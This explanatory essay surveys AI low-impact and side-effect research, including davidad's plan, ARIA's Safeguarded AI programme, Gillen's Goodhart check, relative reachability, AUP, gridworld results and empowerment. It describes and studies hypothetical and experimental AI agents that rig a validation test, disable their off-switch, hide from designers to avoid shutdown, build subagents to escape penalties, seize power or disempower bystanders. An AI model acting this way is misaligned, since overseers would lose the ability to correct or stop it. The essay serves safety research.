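Davidad defines the status quo as a world in which no powerful AI acts. This inaction baseline is broader than Armstrong and Levinstein's, which removed only the AI in question. It would capture the combined effect of fifty AIs that each change very little, because the baseline contains none of them. It would also give each of those AIs a reason to undo the others' work. Any penalty on divergence from a baseline can reward an AI for controlling people so that they behave as forecast. Davidad hopes to remove this incentive by making the models deeply uncertain about human behaviour.

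Finally, the AI shuts down when a timer runs out. An AI needs time to benefit from seizing power, so a short deadline gives it less reason to try. Each shutdown also lets people change course, provided the specification has kept them physically and mentally intact. The right length for the deadline is unclear. The 2022 post suggests that the top-level system might run for decades, which leaves plenty of time to benefit from seizing power.

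### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The specification also has to rule out catastrophe, and davidad doesn't want it to depend on a full account of human values. The 2022 post instead proposes the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). According to this hypothesis, there is a set of features of the world's course that people can understand and that existing science is enough to keep near zero. If all the features stay near zero, the hypothesis holds, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe.

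*Safety First*, a post that davidad endorsed and that consists mostly of quotations about his plan, gives the example of someone who understands nothing about music but can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The sound level is an indicator that stands in for a kind of safety that would be harder to define directly.

Armstrong's billions of indicators and davidad's features must each be chosen so that no catastrophe can happen without changing at least one item in the set. Armstrong relied on the number and variety of his indicators to make that likely, while davidad wants a list short enough for people to follow the argument that it is sufficient.

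The leading candidates for the features concern boundaries. A *Markov blanket* is the set of variables through which the inside of a system and the outside world affect each other. For a person, it would include the skin and the senses. The AI would have to avoid violating such boundaries at several levels of the world model. *Safety First* reports that davidad thinks this would probably allow an AI to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. The rule would therefore exclude the task that Armstrong and Levinstein used to introduce low impact.

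An AI also cannot bring every feature close to zero on its first day, presumably because people were already violating each other's boundaries before it started. In a footnote, davidad adds an initial period during which the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure and the score counts only the difference its own actions make. So this version also needs a baseline, at least at first.

A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubted that any finite set of rules would ensure existential safety. Another reader, commenting on davidad's 2023 list, gave a hard case where AI-written propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane. A specification that forbids this seems to need a way to tell good arguments from manipulative ones, which is close to needing a theory of human values after all.

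Davidad replied that the sealed AI never argues with people about what is good, and that the only argument it may submit is a proof that its plan meets the specification. The penalty on divergence and the uncertainty about human behaviour would then steer the search away from plans that use propaganda. The reader asked how davidad would define "divergence", since anything useful the AI does will have unpredictable effects on people's later lives, and the definition has to permit those effects while excluding propaganda. This seems the right question to press. Counting only high-level variables would avoid penalising small accidental effects, but people's beliefs are surely a high-level variable, and much harmless work changes them.

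### Can a program check the plan?

The architecture depends on *model checking*, in which a program proves that a system will behave as specified in every situation a model allows. A third reader objected that this can't scale, even in principle, because a model of the real world has far too many states and actions to list. The checker can run until it reaches its computing limit and miss some of them, or it can group similar states together, in which case the result depends on how well it groups them.

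Davidad accepted that there is a trade-off but denied that it makes the results unsound. The technique is *interval MDP abstraction* (an MDP, or Markov decision process, models how actions lead from one state to another with certain probabilities). When the checker lumps many states into one, it records a range of probabilities wide enough to cover all of them, and the proof uses the worst value in the range. Coarser lumps give wider ranges and therefore a weaker guarantee, but the guarantee still holds for the model.

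Suppose the pumps really have a 0.05% chance of failing on any day, and lumping widens this to a range that goes up to 0.1%. Over 30 days the true risk of failure is about 1.5%, but the checker can guarantee only that it is below 3%. If the specification allows 2%, the checker rejects a plan that meets it. Davidad calls this kind of failure "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI's sudden and uncontrolled growth in power.

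The answer shows that an inadequate checker would make the architecture useless rather than dangerous, but it doesn't show that the checker would ever approve a useful plan. Davidad doesn't expect existing methods to scale well either. Powerful AI would have to guide the search for proofs, which is safe if the AI can affect only how long the search takes and not whether the checker accepts a false proof. Davidad thinks the hard part is finding a good framework for building the world model.

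A proof also guarantees nothing about the world if every model in the set is wrong in the same way. Davidad once criticised similar proposals on the grounds that a model is not the world itself, but now thinks people could make good enough models. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) was unconvinced about the modelling, the checking and the politics, and asked how anyone would prove the safety of a robot factory designed by a superintelligence, or of the software that AIs write for people to run on their own computers.

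### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Davidad took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and in 2024 marked the earlier draft as largely outdated. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began that year to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

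ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that the agency stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because frontier models had improved so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for applications in physical systems. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency explains that it had hoped dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available, but that this had turned out to be wrong.

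Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with davidad as technical adviser. Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), redirects the £18 million once meant for training AI to tools for formal modelling and proof. It also concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page was advertising rolling funding for cybersecurity work.

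Formal proof has its best record in cybersecurity. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But an operating system's core is tiny compared with a national economy, and Ammann notes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. AI may change that, and the programme relies on it doing so.

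The older idea remains in one detail of the thesis, where a specification can cap the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", which is an inaction baseline. But the programme is building tools that an Open Agency Architecture would need, not an AI that holds the world near its expected course.

### Keeping some indicators in reserve

Formal proof doesn't help if the specification has a loophole. Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) is about noticing the loophole in time. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once someone uses it as a target.

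Gillen borrows a method from machine learning. A model can overfit, meaning it does very well on its training data by learning quirks that don't hold elsewhere. To detect this, researchers hold back part of the data, the *validation set*, and test the finished model on it. To do the same with a goal, the designers have to describe what they want several times. They give the planner some of the descriptions, the *target goal*, and keep the rest as a *validation goal*.

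For the strawberry, the target goal might include how the copy looks from various angles, its approximate chemical make-up, and how much energy the plan uses. It would also require the world outside the room to be the same as if the AI had done nothing. The designers would keep in reserve the number and types of cells, a ban on machines that copy themselves, and a list of outside indicators: world population, energy use, the biomass within 100 kilometres after 50 days and after 5,000 days, and nearby electromagnetic radiation.

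The planner in this example already has a general rule against side effects. The indicators are meant to show whether it has found a way around that rule.

Gillen's simpler example is an AI that fetches coffee. The target goal is that in five minutes the user has hot coffee on the desk. The validation goal contains nine further conditions:

- The building's use of energy, water and gas stays within normal bounds.
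- There are no loud noises in the house.
- The number of people in the house stays the same.
- The plan doesn't change how many people will visit over the next week.
- Electromagnetic radiation stays roughly normal.
- People nearby spend about as much money as usual.
- No information that anyone could act on leaves the building.
- The AI boils the water in the kitchen kettle.
- It uses the coffee grounds in the cupboard.

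A plan to boil the kettle and make the coffee passes. Suppose the AI instead decides that ordering from ten cafés at once is the surest way to succeed. That plan meets the target goal but fails on visitors, money, outgoing information, the kettle and the grounds. The AI does not then try its second-best plan, because the failure is evidence that the target goal is unsafe. Somebody has to rewrite the goal.

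When a plan fails Gillen's check, the designers learn that something is wrong with what they asked for, whereas Armstrong's penalty would simply make the AI choose another plan. But if the designers keep adjusting the target goal until some plan passes, they are in effect training on the validation set, and a pass no longer means much.

### A planner that knows about the check

The simple version fails if the planner knows that a check is coming, because it will then treat the check as one more obstacle. If each of the nine conditions independently had a 30% chance of catching any given bad plan, about 4% of bad plans would get past all nine. That is a decent filter when the planner is unaware of it, but otherwise the planner can search for a plan among the 4%.

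Gillen's answer is to change what the agent wants. Let g be the target goal, and let h be the statement that the designers specified g correctly. The agent's goal is then

$$u = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } h \text{ is true} \\ \text{shut down} & \text{if } h \text{ is false.} \end{cases}$$

The agent doesn't know whether h is true, so it has a reason to find out. It runs its own planner on g alone and checks the plan against the validation goal. If the plan passes, the agent pursues g. Otherwise it shuts down. During the test run, the planner must believe that its plan will be carried out directly. Gillen calls this a load-bearing assumption and considers it reasonable because game-playing programs already simulate opponents without similar trouble.

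The agent must also treat h as a settled fact it cannot influence, like something that happened yesterday. To see why, suppose the agent thinks h is 70% likely. Achieving g is worth 1 if h is true. The table shows the expected value of testing honestly and of rigging the test.

| What h means to the agent | Value of shutting down | Honest test | Rigged pass | Rigged failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
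| A settled fact | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| A settled fact | 2 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whatever the test reports | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Whatever the test reports | 2 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If h is a settled fact, rigging the test only leads the agent to do the wrong thing by its own standards, so the agent does best not to rig it, whatever shutting down is worth. If the designers mistakenly define h so that it means only the test result, the agent rigs a pass when shutting down is worth little. As a safeguard, Gillen suggests making shutdown worth more than the task. A faulty agent would then cheat to switch itself off, which is inconvenient but safe.

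### Objections in the comments

One commenter argued that the check would also block good ideas. People want AI to find clever, unconventional solutions, but they call a strange plan clever if they like the result and an exploit if they don't, so a system that stops exploits will also stop clever plans. Gillen replied that the two differ because an exploit takes advantage of a gap between what the designers wrote and what they want. If the validation goal contains only things the designers truly want, they lose nothing by using it.

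The coffee list doesn't meet that standard. People want a quiet house and no surprise visitors, but few care which kettle the AI uses. If someone had bought a coffee machine that morning, an AI that used it would fail the check, and nobody would benefit. The commenter drew the same distinction between conditions people want for their own sake and conditions that only describe the solution they expect, and Gillen agreed that the post contained some of the second kind. World population and nearby biomass are safer choices for the reserve list, since a new way of copying a strawberry shouldn't affect them.

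Another commenter argued that an agent that understands the world will know it can influence whether its plan passes, so it must either believe something false or be tempted to interfere. Gillen answered that the agent knows it could rig the test but doesn't want to, just as a patient wouldn't falsify a medical test that decides their treatment. The commenter replied that patients want accurate results because they already want to be well. Similarly, accurate validation is useful to the AI only if it already wants what people really want, which the commenter said can't be assumed.

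The commenter also made a more formal argument. A useful agent must prefer some plans to others, say A⁺ to A. If its preferences are complete and consistent, it can't rank shutting down equal to both. It must therefore either prefer A⁺ to shutting down, which gives it a reason to help A⁺ pass, or prefer shutting down to A, which gives it a reason to make A fail. Gillen replied that this argument leaves h out of the description of the outcomes. The agent may well hope that h is true, as a patient hopes for good news, and still gain nothing from a false result.

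Gillen's argument is the stronger one in this exchange if the designers can give the AI the goal u and have it treat h as a settled fact, but that is a demanding condition. Gillen admits that specifying such a belief inside an advanced AI's world model could be very difficult, and that the scheme requires people to understand the AI well enough to find and modify its beliefs and goals.

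## The case for protecting options instead of indicators

Armstrong, davidad and Gillen all ask someone to list features of the world that an AI should leave alone. Other researchers think the present values of those features are the wrong thing to protect. "Impact isn't about a list of variables," writes Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. On this view, an action has a large impact if it closes off futures that were possible before or opens up new ones, even if none of the listed features changes today.

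One argument for this view, from Krakovna (2018) in *AI Safety*, is that a penalty on distance from the default outcome is symmetric. If the indicator is the number of intact vases, breaking a vase changes it by one, and so does rescuing a vase that was about to fall. The AI receives the same penalty for both, although only the breakage is irreversible.

Another argument for protecting options is that designers make mistakes when they specify goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes designers repeatedly stating a goal, watching what the AI does and correcting the goal. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes a little time, but if it breaks an expensive machine, the corrected goal may no longer be achievable. So the robot should keep the right goal achievable even before anyone has stated it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side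 effects* suggests that keeping the right goal achievable may be more feasible than guaranteeing that an AI learns it.

An agent can preserve its ability to achieve the true human goal without knowing what that goal is, Alex Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021). Turner and colleagues assume that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve often makes others harder too. Breaking a machine hinders every goal that needs the machine, and spilling paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. If the agent stays able to achieve many unrelated goals, it has probably stayed able to achieve the right one too.

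### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues count states, where a state is a complete description of a small world. Let ρ(x, s) stand for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s:

$$\rho(x,s) = \max_{\text{behaviour}} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right].$$

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the state, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away counts for 0.9 and a state two steps away for 0.81. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and ρ is the probability that the agent can reach the state at all.

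*Relative reachability* compares the state a that the agent has brought about with the baseline state b:

$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b,s) - \rho(a,s),\ 0\big).$$

For each state in the set S, the formula takes the reachability the agent has lost, counting any gain as zero. It then averages these losses over all the states.

The average makes the penalty grow with the damage. An older method based the penalty only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. After one irreversible act it can't, whatever it does next, so breaking a hundred vases brings no larger penalty than breaking one.

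### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues use goals in place of states. The designers supply a set of *auxiliary goals*, which the agent never has to pursue. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total score the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and afterwards pursued nothing but goal i. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) adds up how much an action changes these figures:

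$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The size of this number means little by itself. Someone could score a goal in tens rather than ones without changing how an agent would pursue it, and the penalty would become ten times larger. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

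With u for the task score and λ for the penalty weight, the agent's score for an action is

$$u(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

Scaling also helps a designer choose λ. In their experiments, finishing the task earns 1 point and ends the run, after which the agent can achieve no auxiliary goal. PENALTY then equals SCALE, and finishing is worth 1 − λ. The agent never finishes if λ is above 1, so a designer can start there and lower λ.

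Relative reachability is roughly the special case of AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state, except that it penalises only losses in the agent's ability to achieve those goals, while AUP also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues include gains with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead the designers to switch the agent off, then hiding from them raises the agent's ability to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

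Counting gains also makes AUP a direct limit on power. Armstrong would infer that an AI had become too powerful from a disturbance in something on his list, such as a warmer Venus. AUP measures how much the agent could do, before it has done any of it. *Towards a New Impact Measure* counts actions as impact both when they use up resources, leaving less for other goals, and when they acquire resources, which helps with nearly every goal. The post also proves, for its own formal version, that an agent can't change how well it could achieve one goal without changing how well it could achieve some other goal.

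### A vase and a box

Suppose a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot can go round the vase or save time by knocking it over. The room has four states, since the box is either at the start or moved, and the vase is either whole or broken. The robot can carry the box back later, but nobody can mend the vase. The baseline is the room as the robot found it, and γ is 1.

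The robot can reach all four states from the baseline. If it goes around the vase, it can still reach all four, so the relative reachability penalty is zero. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

For AUP, this example uses three auxiliary goals: vase whole, vase broken, and box at the start. To keep the arithmetic simple, each goal counts as 1 if the robot can still achieve it and 0 if it can't, so SCALE is 3. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer achieve the first goal, so the scaled penalty is 1/3.

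The table sets these beside three indicator lists. Each list adds up how many of its indicators have changed.

| Plan | Relative reachability | Scaled AUP | List with neither box nor vase | List with the box only | List with box and vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Break the vase | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A list that omits the vase gives both plans the same score, and a list that includes the box penalises the robot for doing the task. The longest list ranks the plans correctly only because its score is the sum of the changes. If the score were the largest change instead, both plans would score 1. A list containing only the vase would work as well as either options measure, but its author would have to know in advance that the vase needed protecting.

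The zeros in the first row depend on the box being movable in both directions. If the box has to go down a one-way chute, going round the vase also makes two states unreachable, and relative reachability gives it a penalty of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for breaking the vase. The penalty then applies to the task itself too, as it does with the omelette.

Discounting penalizes even reversible changes. If γ is 0.9, and moving the box and breaking the vase take one step each, the penalty is 0.0475 for moving the box to go round the vase and 0.475 for breaking the vase. A small penalty for moving the box seems about right, since it inconveniences anyone who wants the box back where it was.

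### What the gridworlds showed

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested both measures on *gridworlds*, small boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues combined each measure with all three baselines and added the older test of whether the agent could return to the baseline. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 runs. A hidden score recorded whether it had learned to behave well, with 1 for ideal behaviour and 0 for the fault the board was built to expose.

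On one board, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. An agent with no penalty scored 0. Relative reachability and the AUP measure scored close to 1 with every baseline. The older test scored 0 with every baseline. On either route, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position, so both routes incurred the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one.

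Two other boards, both with conveyor belts, test whether a penalty itself causes bad behavior. On the first, a dish of sushi moves towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room for an unrelated task. With the starting-state baseline, both options measures scored 0 because the agent took the dish off the belt. On the second, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well on every board.

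An agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 on the sushi board and 0.98 on the vase board. So only the box board shows that a penalty can help, while the two belt boards show that a well-chosen baseline keeps the penalty from doing harm. The researchers also picked the best of eight penalty weights for each board using the hidden score, which a real-world designer would not have.

Turner and colleagues used five boards, each with one thing the agent should avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. Every agent in the table except the one with no penalty had a perfect model of the board and planned nine steps ahead.

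| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

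Turner and colleagues attribute this result to two design choices, not to AUP's use of goals instead of states. Their version of relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. AUP fails the same boards when it makes those choices. It fails the vase board with the inaction baseline and the off-switch board when it counts only losses. They expect that relative reachability would pass all five boards with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. Krakovna and colleagues similarly found that, with the inaction baseline, the versions that counted only losses disabled the off-switch. But they warned that a penalty on gains can also hold an agent back from making changes that people want.

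A simpler AUP agent, which learned without a model of the board, failed the off-switch test. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second, so acting at once appears to gain it only one more step switched on. With γ at 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas comparing a future in which the agent stays on with one in which it is off would give 250. The planning agents avoided this mistake because they simulated several steps of doing nothing after each action.

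The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary goals were enough to stop the agent wedging the crate. Turner and colleagues generated each goal by giving every state a random score. If the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, it should have taken an enormous number of random goals to get one that resembled "leave the crate alone". On a board with a few dozen states, though, every random goal gives some score to every possible position of the crate. Random goals may cover a larger world much less well.

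### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley thought both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. They had built a suitable test, SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The player earns points for growing grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Fragile green patterns grow nearby, but the score doesn't depend on what happens to them.

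Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on this game, which has billions of states, too many to give each one a random score. The agent explored for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do this, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty. This version averaged the penalty over the auxiliary goals and did not divide by SCALE.

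The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Grow grey cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% as many |
| Grow grey cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% as many |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% as many |
| Grow grey cells while yellow cells spread at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

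This result was striking in 2020 because many people assumed that caution had to reduce performance. Turner and colleagues also trained an agent that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value, which amounts to an indicator list with an entry for each cell. This agent earned less reward than AUP on every task, but it did less damage than AUP on two of the three tasks in which nothing changed by itself. On the task with spreading yellow cells, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

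That last failure is stronger evidence against the starting-state baseline than against indicators. Yellow cells would have spread whatever the agent did, and the agent was penalized for every one. The experiment didn't test a list of cells with an inaction baseline, but Turner and colleagues used something very similar to grade the agents. Their side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with where the green cells would have been if the game had evolved without the agent. They knew what they wanted to protect, so an indicator was the natural way to check whether the agent had protected it.

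It isn't clear why AUP worked. If it worked because preserving many abilities preserves the right one, more auxiliary goals should help. They did on the small boards, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one, which surprised the researchers. One of their guesses was that the penalty happened to act as a useful training hint, since AUP agents sometimes learned the task itself faster. Raising the penalty weight eventually made the agent stop moving. The agents were tested on the same levels they trained on, except in one set of runs that used a new level every time, where AUP still caused less damage than no penalty.

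### An agent that builds another agent

In early 2020 Armstrong argued that an agent can get around AUP by building a second agent. *Appendix*, his post on how a subagent could become powerful, describes a robot that has to press a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Any robot that enters one of the alcoves along the corridor can teleport from then on. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that a robot can't reach without teleporting.

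The robot's ability to achieve that goal depends on its distance from an alcove. At the start it needs two moves to reach one and a third to jump, so if γ is 0.9, its value for the red button is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A step closer would raise that to 0.81, a step further away would lower it to 0.66, and AUP penalises both changes. So far AUP works as intended, because with a large enough penalty weight the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from an alcove, and never learns to teleport.

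Now suppose the parts for a second robot are lying next to the first. The first robot assembles them without moving any closer to an alcove, so its own value stays at 0.73 and it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing, which is never penalized under the stepwise baseline. The second robot walks into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it, and the first robot gets the reward. If the corridor is long enough, this is the best plan available.

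The formula measures what the first robot could do if it turned its efforts to the red button, but not what the two robots could do together. The first robot can even program the second to help or hinder it by exactly the amount needed to keep this value constant, in circumstances that will never arise.

Turner called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement" in his reply. His next design dropped the auxiliary goals and penalised the agent for becoming more able to achieve its main goal. Armstrong answered that once the second robot exists, the first can still do nothing forever without being penalised. The new design would also no longer protect the vase, because breaking it doesn't make a robot any better at its task.

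In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong judged that the subagent trick does much more damage to AUP's purpose than to that of relative reachability, at least with the inaction baseline. AUP is meant to keep the agent weak, and a powerful helper defeats that purpose. Relative reachability is meant to keep many states within the agent's reach, and the agent would still be penalized if its helper cut some of them off. A commenter replied that both formulas allow the same excess power, and that only AUP was meant to prevent it. Relative reachability's advantage therefore offers little reassurance to anyone worried about an AI taking control of a country. An indicator list with an inaction baseline does better here because it counts changes no matter who causes them.

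### Choosing the states and the goals

In the vase example, AUP gave the right answer because two of its three goals involved the vase. With the goals "box at the start", "box moved" and "lights off", AUP would not have penalized breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues suggest giving an agent goals it has already learned from relevant earlier tasks, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets, so that it would avoid interfering with any of them. This is attractive because one goal can stand in for many separate prohibitions, but someone still has to choose the earlier tasks.

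Relative reachability has no list of goals, but its penalty depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the description of the room also records where the pieces of a broken vase lie, in eight possible arrangements that the robot can change at will. The room now has 18 states, of which 16 contain a broken vase. Breaking the vase still puts only two states out of reach, so the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.11, although the accident is the same.

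Like Armstrong, Krakovna doubts that an impact measure can be useful without some information about what people value. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Krakovna suggested putting that information into the description of states or the weights on different options. Krakovna was unsure whether designers might then as well teach the AI human preferences directly, but thought that a separate low-impact term would at least make the AI's objective easier for people to inspect.

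Some harms barely reduce future options. A robot that plays loud music outside a house every night and stops each morning may leave every future state as reachable as before. The residents would still object, and an indicator for noise would register the harm. Krakovna acknowledges in a 2018 post that people may care about effects that don't reduce future options. She suggests adding other considerations to the measure, but warns that they may bring back the incentive to undo good work.

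Measuring options can also take a lot of computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. A board with 50 states has 2,500 pairs, but a house with 40 objects, each in one of two positions, has about a trillion states and more than 10²⁴ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure isn't practical beyond gridworlds, and propose using a set of representative states. AUP needs only one learned value function for each goal, but learning even one took a fifth of the training in SafeLife. Both measures also need a definition of doing nothing. In a gridworld this is just one of the available actions, but it is much less obvious for a company's AI agent halfway through a job.

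*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the value functions with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller models, and penalises an action when its scores differ from those of a cautious default. After each action, the method raises the penalty weight if a loss occurred and lowers it slightly if not, which keeps the long-run rate of losses near a chosen target. The guarantee covers only observable losses, and it holds only if a high enough weight would make the agent safe.

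AUP also appears in larger designs. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi uses a version based on the agent's beliefs as one of five components. The other four are deference to people, keeping the off-switch working, truthfulness and a limited reward for the task.

### Reachable states and lost influence

AUP and relative reachability both measure what the agent can do as a stand-in for what people can do, but the two can differ. If a robot locks someone in a room and keeps the key, the robot has lost no options, because it can open the door whenever it likes.

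Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a measure based on reachable states can miss a person's loss of influence. Their alternative is *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's own actions determine what happens next. In a lift that serves four floors, if the buttons work, the passenger's choice determines where the lift goes, and empowerment is 2 bits, the information needed to pick one floor out of four. If the building's AI starts sending the lift to random floors, the passenger can still end up on any of them, but pressing a button makes no difference, so empowerment is zero.

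Yang and colleagues built 400 small gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned to help the user either by increasing the user's empowerment or by working out the user's goal. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under an assistant that acted at random.

The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. When it tried to work out the user's goal, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. When it maximised the user's empowerment, an objective that already accounted for a bystander moving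 at random, it disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts.

The experiment shows that helping one person often harms another, but these assistants trained without any penalty on side effects, so it doesn't test whether relative reachability or AUP would have prevented the harm. The number of cases counted as disempowerment also depends on the choice of a random assistant as the reference. In one layout the bystander starts behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves the box. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by chance, so leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment, although it would count as no effect against an inaction baseline.

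Rewarding the assistant for the empowerment of both the user and the bystander was a partial remedy. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally but had no principled way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

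### Which variables, or which futures

Designers who hold indicators fixed have to know which variables matter, or at least which ones a dangerous plan would disturb. In the example of the room with the box, they have to think of including the vase among the indicators.

Designers who protect options don't have to name the vase as something valuable, but the AI's model of the room must distinguish a whole vase from a broken one and include the fact that nobody can mend it. The designers also have to decide which futures matter, and to whom. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.1 if the two states with a whole vase have a weight of 0.05 each, and 0.9 if they have a weight of 0.45 each.

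## The case for specifying or learning which changes matter

Relative reachability gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Some researchers conclude that no neutral measure of change can identify which changes matter, and that designers therefore need a way to get human values into the AI.

### Two consequences of one cure

Yudkowsky's article on low impact makes the main argument. A cancer cure has side effects that designers should allow, such as patients noticing that they feel better, hospitals losing income and the population growing. An AI that tried to prevent these effects could be dangerous, since it might kill people to keep the death rate unchanged. But exempting every consequence of the completed task from the penalty would allow too much. The exemption would also cover a cure that kept copying itself after the last tumour was gone until it had consumed the biosphere,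 because that is a consequence of the completed task too.

The two cases differ because people are happy for patients to feel better but would mind losing the biosphere. To recognise that difference, an AI needs to know what people value. "Low impact" was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

Yudkowsky considers whether an AI could exempt only the consequences that most methods of doing a task share, a rule that doesn't mention values. If an AI paints every car pink, almost any method will lead the owners to notice, but very few will release machines that eat the neighbours. A task such as shutting down a nuclear power plant is a problem for this rule, because people would want the AI to err on the side of releasing no radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown released some.

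Measures based on options have the same problem. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri find that relative reachability, AUP and a related method all fail to distinguish good large effects from bad ones. They think this matters because people may need an AI to do something drastic, such as defending them against other AIs.

Yudkowsky still had some hope for low impact. The concept may have a much simpler core than "avoid bad impacts", and if so, an AI could learn it from a manageable amount of training. Designers might need to list only a few further effects as permitted, such as patients feeling healthier and more people being alive, and could tell the AI to minimise the rest. They could use even a measure that doesn't distinguish good effects from bad to sort a plan's predicted effects by size, so that human operators see every large one before they approve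 the plan.

The last suggestion fits the way people use AI agents now. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. The user would want to know about the card beforehand, but it is such a small change to the world that it might come far down a list sorted by size. It belongs near the top because it would surprise the user, so even deciding which changes to show people requires some idea of what they care about.

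### A whitelist of permitted changes

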